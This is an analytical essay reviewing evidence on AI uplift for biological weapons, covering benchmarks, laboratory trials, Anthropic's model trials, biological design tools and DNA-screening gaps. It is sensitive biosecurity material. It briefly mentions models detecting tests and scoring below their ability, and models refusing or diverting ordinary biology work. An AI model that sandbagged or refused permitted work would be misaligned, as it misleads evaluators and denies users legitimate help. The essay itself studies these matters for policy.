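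Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the results of a similar exercise, in which graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but objected that Anthropic had not stated what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without that number, outsiders cannot use the published results to check the decision. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the decision on Mythos 5.1, also noted that it depended heavily on exercises with human experts, which are hard for anyone else to repeat.

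The thresholds also change. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of an earlier system card, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a line and more on assessing overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had replaced simpler definitions with more specific ones. Specific definitions are easier to apply, but a reader comparing two system cards has to check that a threshold's label means the same thing in both.

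Safeguards also hinder people with no harmful intent. Claude Fable 5 passed some biology questions to a less capable model as a precaution. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic reported that a change in August had cut these cases by about 85%, and that users would notice the difference in everyday tasks such as interpreting lab results. Turner ran into the same problem with other models. He asked AI agents to fact-check his review of biosecurity tests, but nearly every model refused some of the work because of the subject, and he eventually did the checking himself.

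Deciding to add safeguards also protects nobody where they are switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026, the first eleven months after Anthropic introduced them.

### What the scores leave out

Benchmarks test what a model knows, but making a weapon also requires handling living material. Ho and Berg accept that written questions cannot measure physical laboratory skill. They think sceptics may exaggerate its importance, because virologists who discuss these risks do not single it out as the main obstacle. Much tacit knowledge is not physical, such as knowing why an experiment failed, and the VCT tests some of that. High VCT scores should therefore worry anyone who thought language models could not supply any tacit knowledge.

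The tests also leave out most of the infrastructure an attacker would need. Ho and Berg quote virologists who say that suitable laboratories are expensive and "difficult to acquire without being noticed". Some people already have access to one, though, so this objection applies more to a lone beginner than to a trained scientist.

Benchmarks also break a long process into parts. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a speaker from SecureBio explained that an individual test mainly aims to measure one specific capability. A model could do well on each part and still fail to guide somebody through the whole process, because mistakes at one step affect the next. Tests that cover longer tasks avoid some of this problem. Anthropic treats a score above 80% on its two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87%. But these tasks still end in a written design that nobody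 tries out in a laboratory.

Even a realistic test can give high scores to wrong answers. Anthropic plans to drop an automated test of DNA design because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work. It acknowledges that the grading could pass a design that would fail biologically and reject one that might succeed. In 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* warned against basing policy on tests of uncertain validity and called for clear controls and more realistic conditions. Turner's 2026 review discusses the same problem.

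Outsiders can say even less about tests whose details developers keep private. Ho and Berg had trouble interpreting Anthropic's threshold of five times the baseline in one trial with human participants. The baseline was 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and the company had not published the range of possible scores. They accept that some secrecy is necessary, but knowing the range wouldn't help an attacker.

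Developers run most of these tests themselves, and a company that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a release or add costly safeguards. That gives it a reason to test less thoroughly or report less. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house, though outside experts also took part. Its decisions to add safeguards are somewhat more credible because they went against its interest in a reassuring result. But a company can also benefit from a reputation for building powerful models, which weakens this argument.

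Developers also differed in how much biological testing they reported. In June 2025, Ho and Berg counted ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They found no published information about whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. The last three release open-weight models, so there was least public evidence about some of the models that would be hardest to control.

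### The case for running benchmarks anyway

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* gives the best reply to these objections. SecureBio builds many of the tests and so has an interest in their reputation, but it concedes most of the criticism, including that the link between test scores and potential harm is "poorly understood". It ranks benchmarks, as evidence, above theoretical arguments and below laboratory trials with human participants. It compares this to medicine, where researchers test a drug on cells before they test it on patients.

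Cost is a large part of the argument for using benchmarks. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model. A trial large enough to detect a realistic effect costs millions, and SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one a year. If governments and developers accepted only trials, they would usually be making decisions about untested models.

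Benchmarks can also show that a model lacks an ability. A model that cannot answer basic questions about a technique is unlikely to guide a beginner through it. This works only if testers draw out the model's full ability, and a determined user may draw out more than they did. Models may also detect that they are being tested and score below their true ability. SecureBio points out that wrongly declaring a model safe could do far more harm than wrongly declaring it dangerous.

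That use is becoming less valuable as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.1 far exceeded the experts' average on the VCT, so the test can no longer provide reassurance about it, and even a perfect score would not show how many more novices would succeed with its help. SecureBio proposes linking benchmarks to laboratory trials. Researchers would record where trial participants failed and whether the model had misled them, then check whether a benchmark reveals the same weakness. If improvements on the benchmark predicted improvements in the laboratory, a few expensive trials could make the cheap tests much more informative about later models. So far, SecureBio considers only one laboratory trial large enough to start from.

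## Compare the controlled trials of 2025 and 2026

That laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, gave them eight weeks in a real lab and let half of them use the best language models then available. The models did not detectably change how many people completed the core tasks. At about the same time, SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, found that models of the same generation more than tripled novices' accuracy on biology problems they could solve at a computer.

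### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Most of Active Site's participants were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to a group with models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and ran without their safety filters, so refusals were less likely to hide an effect than in RAND's study.

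Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site told them what to achieve but not how. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive and multiplying (cell culture), join pieces of DNA correctly (molecular cloning), and get cells to produce a harmless virus (virus production). They also did a warm-up exercise in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and an extra task in measuring RNA. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the paper on the trial, gives these results:

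| Task | With models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |

Active Site chose the last row in advance as its main measure. Four people with models and five without them completed all three core tasks. The P-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from the models.

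The cell-culture result is easy to misreport because the paper reports it in two ways. Among all 153 participants, 53 of the 77 people with models succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 without, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 51 of 64 and 40 of 64 (P = 0.025). The group with models had 11 more successes in both comparisons, but leaving out 25 people, most of whom had failed, made that difference significant.

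The comparison of all participants is more reliable because it keeps the randomly assigned groups intact. The researchers also compared the groups on several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. With the correction OpenAI used in 2024, even the lower P-value would not be significant. The paper's conclusion that the models "did improve cell culture performance" is therefore slightly too strong. Still, participants with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts, so the models probably helped somewhat.

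### What the pooled estimate adds

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that on a typical task of this kind, language models multiply a novice's success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, the best estimate is that about 14% would succeed with a language model, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. The researchers put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, which is a reason to treat its results as tentative.

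They also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. These results are not independent, because someone who never starts a task is missing from every later step, so an early lead carries forward. The fairest reading is that the models helped people get started and get further, but did not clearly help them finish.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its planners expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial can rule out much larger effects. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13%, so the planners' 40% was far too high.

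The trial's results may also be a poor guide to a real attempt. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous process, so the work was easier than building a virus on one's own. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home, while a determined person could study at home and keep working for much longer.

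### What the experts had predicted

Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a median forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks.

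Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, and biosecurity experts fell in between. The virologists expected the models to raise success by only about a third. Their main mistake was greatly overestimating what beginners could do with the internet alone, perhaps because the work seems easier to people who have done it for years.

Many of the institutions' warnings relied on expert judgement because nobody had run a trial like this one. The result shows that experts overestimated how much chatbots would help novices at the bench in mid-2025. The same experts were not necessarily wrong about later models. After seeing the results, the forecasters still expected success with models to rise, to 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

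### The Los Alamos pilot

Only one other public study has tested the same question in a laboratory in any detail, and it was tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab. Over three days, they tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein related to insulin. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five had only the internet.

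Three of the five people with o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in o1's favour about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the total with o1 rose to four. The paper describes one additional success in the group without it, which would make two, but gives the total as three. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, which makes the comparison even less clear.

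The pilot's observations are more useful than its success counts. An early version of the study used a form of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies like theirs should record exactly where people fail instead of pursuing statistical significance. Recording failures is good advice, but without a larger sample, nobody can tell whether the two additional first-time successes came from the model or from luck. Active Site later showed that one trial can both compare success rates and record where people fail.

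### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also consult several leading models and compare the models' answers.

The abstract's figure of 4.16 times greater accuracy for novices with models is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, and they grow faster than the success rate. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. That is still a large gain, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87.

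On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models, above the virologists' average of 22%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% with the internet and 41% with models, while experts scored 31%. Experts did better on molecular biology, scoring 33% while novices with models scored 25%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so some might have done better with more time.

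Some features of the study may have enlarged the gap. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered all the written questions, switching between the two conditions from task to task. Most were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good answers. The researchers point out that this gave participants little reason to use AI secretly, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no AI. Their score of 5% on the virology test was barely better than guessing.

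The exception among the eight benchmarks was a long virology design task, on which a different group of participants, with science and programming backgrounds, scored 58% without models and 53% with them. All of them received the most important scientific paper on the method. The researchers suspect that this removed the need to search for it, a step where a model might have helped most. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to answer.

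The study's claim about safeguards is less well supported than its claim about accuracy. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. But the main text says that they gave "no indication of difficulty", so the researchers counted participants who didn't mention difficulty as having had little. They also used AI software to classify participants' comments. Asking each participant directly would have produced much better evidence.

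### Developers' trials with trained biologists

AI developers also run trials, usually before releasing a model. Anthropic found notable gains in written plans for acquiring weapons when it tested Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* criticizes earlier trials of this kind for often having only eight to ten participants.

Anthropic's more recent trials have concentrated on people with doctorates. According to its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with no weapons expertise 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for making a virus that is difficult to produce. Scientists had already published a method, so the task tested whether participants could find, understand and assemble existing knowledge. Graders scored each procedure out of 96 and checked it for 18 critical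 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average. Ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6, and ten in an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5 made 5.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people with only the internet. The company had earlier reported that scores with Opus 4.5 were 1.97 times those without it.

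Readers of the system card's chart report different scores for the Mythos Preview trial. Some give 0.64 of the maximum with the model and 0.37 without it. *Section 2*, the unofficial summary, gives 0.27 for a control group and 0.68 for the model working alone. The two control figures may refer to different groups, because the chart also includes the Opus 4.5 trial, which had its own internet-only group of 11. Anthropic's text does not give the scores, so the critical-error figures are safer to quote.

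Nobody wrote a procedure that would have worked. The best had two critical errors, and all but two had at least four. An average of 4.3 errors on 18 critical points means that participants got about 76% of them right. If errors at different points were independent, someone with that record would get all 18 right less than 1% of the time. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 errors notable. At 1.8, the same calculation gives a 15% chance of getting all 18 right. A model can therefore improve written work a great deal before it helps people produce many usable procedures.

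The groups are also too small, and their conditions too different, to show a steady trend. Participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, possibly because they had three days instead of four to use their 16 hours. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. This keeps the comparison stable over time, but it overstates how much a new model adds for someone who could already use a rival company's model.

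In June 2026, Anthropic published further exercises with Claude Mythos 5. Five teams, each with a biologist, a person with operational experience and a skilled user of language models, wrote plans for a catastrophic attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages and the least in acquisition and production. Every plan had critical gaps, and the exercise had no comparison group. Anthropic also reported that, in a separate trial on chemical weapons, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet, a very small baseline group.

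In the most striking result of June, two of three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included plant disease specialists in an exercise on protecting a crop from disease. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had made up for the missing expertise. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reported in September, specialist teams scored slightly higher. With so few teams, either result could depend on who happened to be in them.

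### The trials side by side

| Trial | Participants | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Three-day laboratory task | Late 2024 | 3 of 5 succeeded first time with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| Active Site | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks | Mid-2025 | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Problems at a computer | Early to mid-2025 | Accuracy about 17% with AI, 5% without |
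| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | 21 biologists with doctorates | Written laboratory procedure | November 2025 | Score 1.97 times as high with AI |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 28 biologists with doctorates | Written laboratory procedure | February and April 2026 | 6.6 and 4.3 critical errors; Mythos Preview significantly better than internet only |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | 10 chemists with doctorates | Written plan for a chemical agent | June 2026 | Significant gain reported, but only 3 people without AI |

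### Why gains on paper shrink at the bench

The two large novice studies both used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models does not explain the difference between their results. The choice of statistic cannot explain all of it either. A ratio of success rates has less room to grow when many people succeed without AI. In the cell-culture task, 55% of the internet group succeeded, so no tool could have multiplied the success rate by more than 1.8. Odds ratios do not have this ceiling, but the odds ratio was still lower for cell culture, at about 1.8, than for the computer tasks, at 4.16.

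One reason is that laboratory work depends on things that are easier to show than to describe, such as what healthy cells look like. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Over time, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

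Mistakes also have worse consequences in a laboratory than on a written test, where a participant who gets an answer wrong loses a mark and moves on. In the cloning task, the models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and materials. The group with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

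Novices may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the best model working alone scored 49% on the molecular biology test, while novices using models scored 25%. In Active Site's trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, although a model might have spotted a problem in it. More training for novices might therefore increase uplift. But participants who used the models more did not do measurably better at cell culture, which suggests that heavier use alone would not be enough.

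These results support sceptics who said that knowledge is only part of the problem, but they weaken a common sceptical argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the novices with only the internet learned to keep human cells alive, a skill that Active Site's advisers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. Cloning and virus production, however, were harder than expected, so "tacit knowledge" is too broad a term to predict which tasks will stop a beginner.

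### Is the novice the right person to test?

One reason to test novices is that many of the warnings said AI would let people without training do what only experts could do before. Evidence that AI helps a professor would not support that claim. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold also refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, and Active Site's undergraduates are close to that description.

The case for testing trained people is that they are closer to succeeding. Suppose a task has three steps. A novice with a 10% chance at each step finishes 0.1% of the time, or 0.8% with a tool that doubles the chance at each step. A trained person with a 60% chance at each step finishes about 22% of the time, or about 42% if the same tool raises the chance at each step to 75%. The tool multiplies the novice's success rate by more, but it adds about 20 percentage points to the trained person's rate and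 less than one to the novice's.

Trained people can also ask better questions and catch wrong answers. In Anthropic's exercises with Mythos Preview, experts guiding the model consistently produced attack scenarios that were largely feasible, while those produced by biologists without weapons expertise all had critical shortcomings. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities people already have. But the experts might have produced feasible scenarios without it, so the comparison is stronger evidence that expertise matters than that experts gain more from AI.

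Some evidence points the other way. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this could be an illusion, because people find it harder to notice errors outside their own field. The 2024 results can't settle the question either, since OpenAI gave its experts a more cooperative model than it gave its students. At Active Site, prior biology experience did not measurably change how much the models helped with cell culture, but few participants had much experience, so the trial could not compare novices with trained people.

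Averages may also mislead because a real attacker might be a novice who is unusually able and patient. In Active Site's trial, people who did better on a test of abstract reasoning were considerably more likely to succeed at cell culture, with or without a model. Too few people finished everything for the trial to show whether models help an able, patient novice more than they help the average undergraduate.

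On balance, novices are the right subjects for testing institutions' warnings about novices, and the laboratory evidence for those warnings remains weak. But a trial limited to novices could miss the early signs of a change in who can complete this kind of work. If models become good enough to cause such a change, it will probably appear first among people who already have some training.

### Slow trials and fast models

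The results of any such trial are out of date by the time they are published. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, noted that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too short for an eight-week trial.

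The researcher argued that money is less of an obstacle than people assume. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. This comparison somewhat favors trials, since a finished benchmark costs little to rerun, but the METR post replies that models now outscore experts on most benchmarks within months. Skilled staff were harder to find than money, and the trial took four people more than a year.

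METR's post proposes large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with benchmarks used between trials. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants have been recruited. If a trial then found a dangerous effect, developers could strengthen the safeguards on models already in use. The proposal does not work for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

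The Active Site trial does not show that the models of late 2026 are harmless when novices use them, but its critics cannot assume that newer models would have produced a large effect. Gains on written tasks have so far been a poor guide to gains in the lab, and only repeating the trial with newer models would show whether that has changed.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns trained people. No public trial appears to have compared biologists with and without language models in a wet lab. Active Site has said that its method could extend to doctoral students, and METR's post calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now. Its author expects such studies to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and dangerous topics need closer supervision. Researchers could start with a simpler trial, in which people trained in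 one area of biology attempt harmless, well-established procedures from another. This would require no new dangerous research and would directly test whether the gains that Anthropic measured on paper also appear in the laboratory.

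## Check the separate claim about biological design tools

The trials of 2025 and 2026 tested whether language models help people find information and carry out known laboratory procedures. They neither support nor refute the separate concern that a skilled group could use biological design tools to make something new, because a novice's failure to clone DNA with a chatbot's help is no evidence of what a trained virologist could do with a model that writes genomes.

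Some accounts have confused biological design tools with language models. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* was about models trained on genetic sequences, but it reported that experts at OpenAI and RAND saw no added risk from language models, partly because there was too little data to train them. A shortage of data does limit biological models, but neither OpenAI's study nor RAND's had tested one. In March 2025, the National Academies found "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of design tools and noted that most risk assessments had focused on general chatbots.

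### What the tools do

Some design tools predict the shape a protein will fold into, and others propose a new protein with a desired shape. Genome language models, a newer kind, write DNA sequences much as a chatbot writes sentences. Researchers use all of these to develop medicines and vaccines.

Biological design tools depend on their training data. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, on about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. Scientists have no comparable collection showing which genetic differences make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease.

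A design is a computer file, and somebody has to make the molecule or organism and test it to find out whether it works. AI can reduce the number of candidates a laboratory has to try, but the National Academies concluded that it does not replace making and testing them. Automated laboratories might eventually make that work easier.

The number of tools is growing quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and found that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools. These figures show that there are few barriers to using the software. But the misuse ratings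 are judgements about what a tool might allow, not measurements of how much it helps an attacker.

### The proposal in *Science*

*AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 policy article in *Science* by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, made the most developed case for concern. Five of its ten authors worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and three others had co-written the paper on Evo, a genome language model.

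They argued that the ingredients of a dangerous model "may already exist or soon will", not that existing tools were already dangerous. They wrote that the models of 2024 gave only a blurry picture of a bacterial genome and might be unable to contribute substantially to a pandemic pathogen. But scientists could already produce good data on what makes pathogens harmful, and would soon produce more at lower cost. There was also some evidence that models could extrapolate beyond their training examples.

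Bloomfield and colleagues wanted a US agency to have the power to require an independent evaluation of certain models before release and to impose safety measures if necessary, "with a presumption toward openness". The rule would cover models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large computing power, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, and smaller models trained on especially sensitive data that are not widely available. The category for large models was narrow, because 10²⁶ operations is a thousand times the Biden administration's reporting threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

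They argued that voluntary promises were not enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly and model developers often know little about biosecurity. A developer's precautions also may not last once a model is openly released and anyone can modify it. Evo's developers left certain viruses out of its training data as a precaution, but within weeks of the release other scientists had retrained the model on viruses of that kind. The viruses they used were harmless.

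A second paper, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025), proposed testing for general capabilities, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, because a list of known pathogens would miss new ones. Pannu and colleagues considered only one of their examples, the design of viral variants that evade immunity, "fully realized and scientifically validated". The study they cited for it was designed to forecast how viruses escape immunity, which also helps vaccine developers. The National Academies was more doubtful the same year, and thought a lack of suitable data made such models difficult to train.

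Pannu and colleagues also wrote that nobody outside the developers had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. Such an assessment needs its own methods, because a tester can't put exam questions to a model that outputs DNA. Only a laboratory test, not a computer score, can show whether a design works. Testing a dangerous design could cause an accident, so Pannu and colleagues favoured testing harmless stand-ins.

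### Understanding before regulating

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, objected to the order of these steps. At a CNAS event that Axios covered, she said that producing biological weapons is "very complex, very complicated", and that "we absolutely need to better understand the capability itself" before regulating biological models. Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the *Science* article, replied that governments should listen to what developers expect of the next generation. She added that automated laboratories might reduce the expertise an experiment requires.

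The two positions overlap more than they seem to. Evaluating models before release is one way to gain the understanding Ouagrham-Gormley wanted, and Pannu and colleagues wrote that it would be "extremely informative" to learn that most models lacked the dangerous capabilities. Ouagrham-Gormley's objection is stronger against restrictions on models and compulsory tests that nobody has checked against laboratory results. An agency that relied on such a test could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Cicero's reply gives a reason to start developing tests early, but a developer's expectations are weak evidence about a weapon, since most developers have never studied how weapons are made.

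Congress has not adopted the proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November, no federal law gives regulators broad authority over AI in biology. A July 2026 White House policy on high-risk research also excludes purely computational work unless it involves an "entity of concern".

### What was within reach in 2025

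The National Academies found that existing tools could design toxins but not a virus from scratch. Modifying existing pathogens fell between the two. The tools might be able to model a few specific features related to how harmful a pathogen is, but they could not reliably predict the effect of modifying it.

The committee's main reason was a lack of suitable data. Researchers had shared more than 15 million genome sequences of the virus that causes Covid-19, but had measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them. A model trained on the rest has almost no data from which to learn how differences in sequence change the virus's behavior. Existing biological datasets also contain errors and gaps, and traits such as transmissibility depend on many genes and on the host as well as the virus.

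Gene therapy is a harmless way to test this argument. It uses a family of viruses that cannot reproduce on their own, and researchers have unusually good data on which cells these viruses enter. Even so, the committee found that nobody could reliably design a virus to enter a new kind of cell in a single attempt. Researchers used AI to generate many candidates and narrowed them down through repeated rounds of laboratory work.

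A weapon designer would also need several properties at once, and the committee described meeting many requirements together as an unsolved problem. If, for illustration, 5% of designs met each requirement and the requirements were independent, only one design in 8,000 would meet three of them (0.05³ = 0.000125). A tool that is useful for one property may therefore be nearly useless for a combination.

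It is unclear how long the data limit will last. In Pappas's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, Allison Berke of RAND said researchers don't know whether a model needs data on a particular virus to reproduce it or could extrapolate from a general collection. If models can extrapolate, restricting the most sensitive data would offer less protection than Bloomfield and colleagues hoped.

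### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

In September 2025, six months after the National Academies published its report, a team from Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation, posted a paper on the first complete virus genomes designed by AI. *Science* published it in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect only bacteria. The team tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Three of those outcompeted the natural virus that the team had based the designs on.

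In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, independent scientists disagreed about what this means for safety. Simon Clarke of the University of Reading thought it confirmed that the technology to generate fitter viruses "is here". Jordi García Ojalvo of Pompeu Fabra University thought the risk was lower than with ordinary language models, because researchers had to test the designs one by one and most failed.

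Testing more designs can make up for the low success rate. If each design independently has a 5% chance of working, testing 59 gives a 95% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). A well-equipped laboratory can test that many phages safely. Testing designs for a virus that infects people would be far more difficult and dangerous, and a virus that reproduces in a dish may not spread or cause disease. García Ojalvo's point about testing therefore matters more than his point about efficiency.

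The experiment makes the National Academies' broad statement that no tool could design a virus hard to defend, although it is debatable whether the new phages were designed "from scratch", because they are more than 90% similar to known ones. The National Academies' narrower conclusion, that AI tools could not yet produce a transmissible agent "with epidemic or pandemic potential", still stands. The phage is small and unusually well studied, and half of the working viruses picked up mutations in the laboratory, which suggests that natural evolution helped to finish the designs. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, published by the international vaccine alliance Gavi, says the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

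Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins were less careful in a commentary published alongside the study. "The ability to compose viral genomes using generative AI now exists," they wrote, as quoted by the news site Common Dreams. That is true of one small phage, but the site placed the quote just after a passage about novel bioweapons that might threaten humanity's existence, so a reader could easily have taken it to cover human viruses.

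### Whether screening recognises altered sequences

Companies that make DNA to order often screen orders for dangerous sequences, usually by checking for similarity to known ones. The National Academies warned in March 2025 that AI could redesign a toxin so that it no longer resembled the original closely enough for screening to catch it. Wittmann and colleagues confirmed part of this in October in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), which reported that screening software missed thousands of AI-altered versions of hazardous proteins. The team, which included Microsoft researchers, worked with others in the field to update the software before publishing, and detection improved markedly.

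The study did not show that the altered proteins would be harmful. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University pointed out that the team had not considered whether anyone could make them, and that many might not be feasible. He still thought the risk should be taken seriously. Another expert called it "something to be aware of, but not to be alarmed about".

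*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a harder test, in which the updated software held up fairly well. Two of four programs reliably recognised altered sequences without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz works at Microsoft, which had helped to find and fix the original gap, so a test by a separate group would be useful. He also concluded that the field urgently needs other approaches as AI develops. Here a warning led to a measurement and then to a partial repair, without evidence that an attacker had ever tried to exploit the weakness.

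### Agents that run the tools

Design tools have mostly been for specialists. A reporter for Transformer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database and couldn't make much sense of the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects people to put such questions to AI agents within a few years, and that the agents would run the specialist tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

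This would connect the worry about novices with the worry about new designs, and researchers have begun to measure it. *BioTIER* (2026) describes a benchmark called ABLE that tests how well language models use protein design tools. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, each model in the comparison could produce DNA designs that worked or designs that escaped screening, but none could reliably produce designs that did both.

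Agents don't remove the need for a laboratory either. An agent may clearly explain a design to someone who can't judge whether it is any good, and the novices in Active Site's trial struggled even with established procedures. A trained biologist from a neighbouring field might gain much more. No published trial appears to have tested whether people can use an agent to run a design tool and then build the resulting design.

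### Better or worse supported than the chatbot claims?

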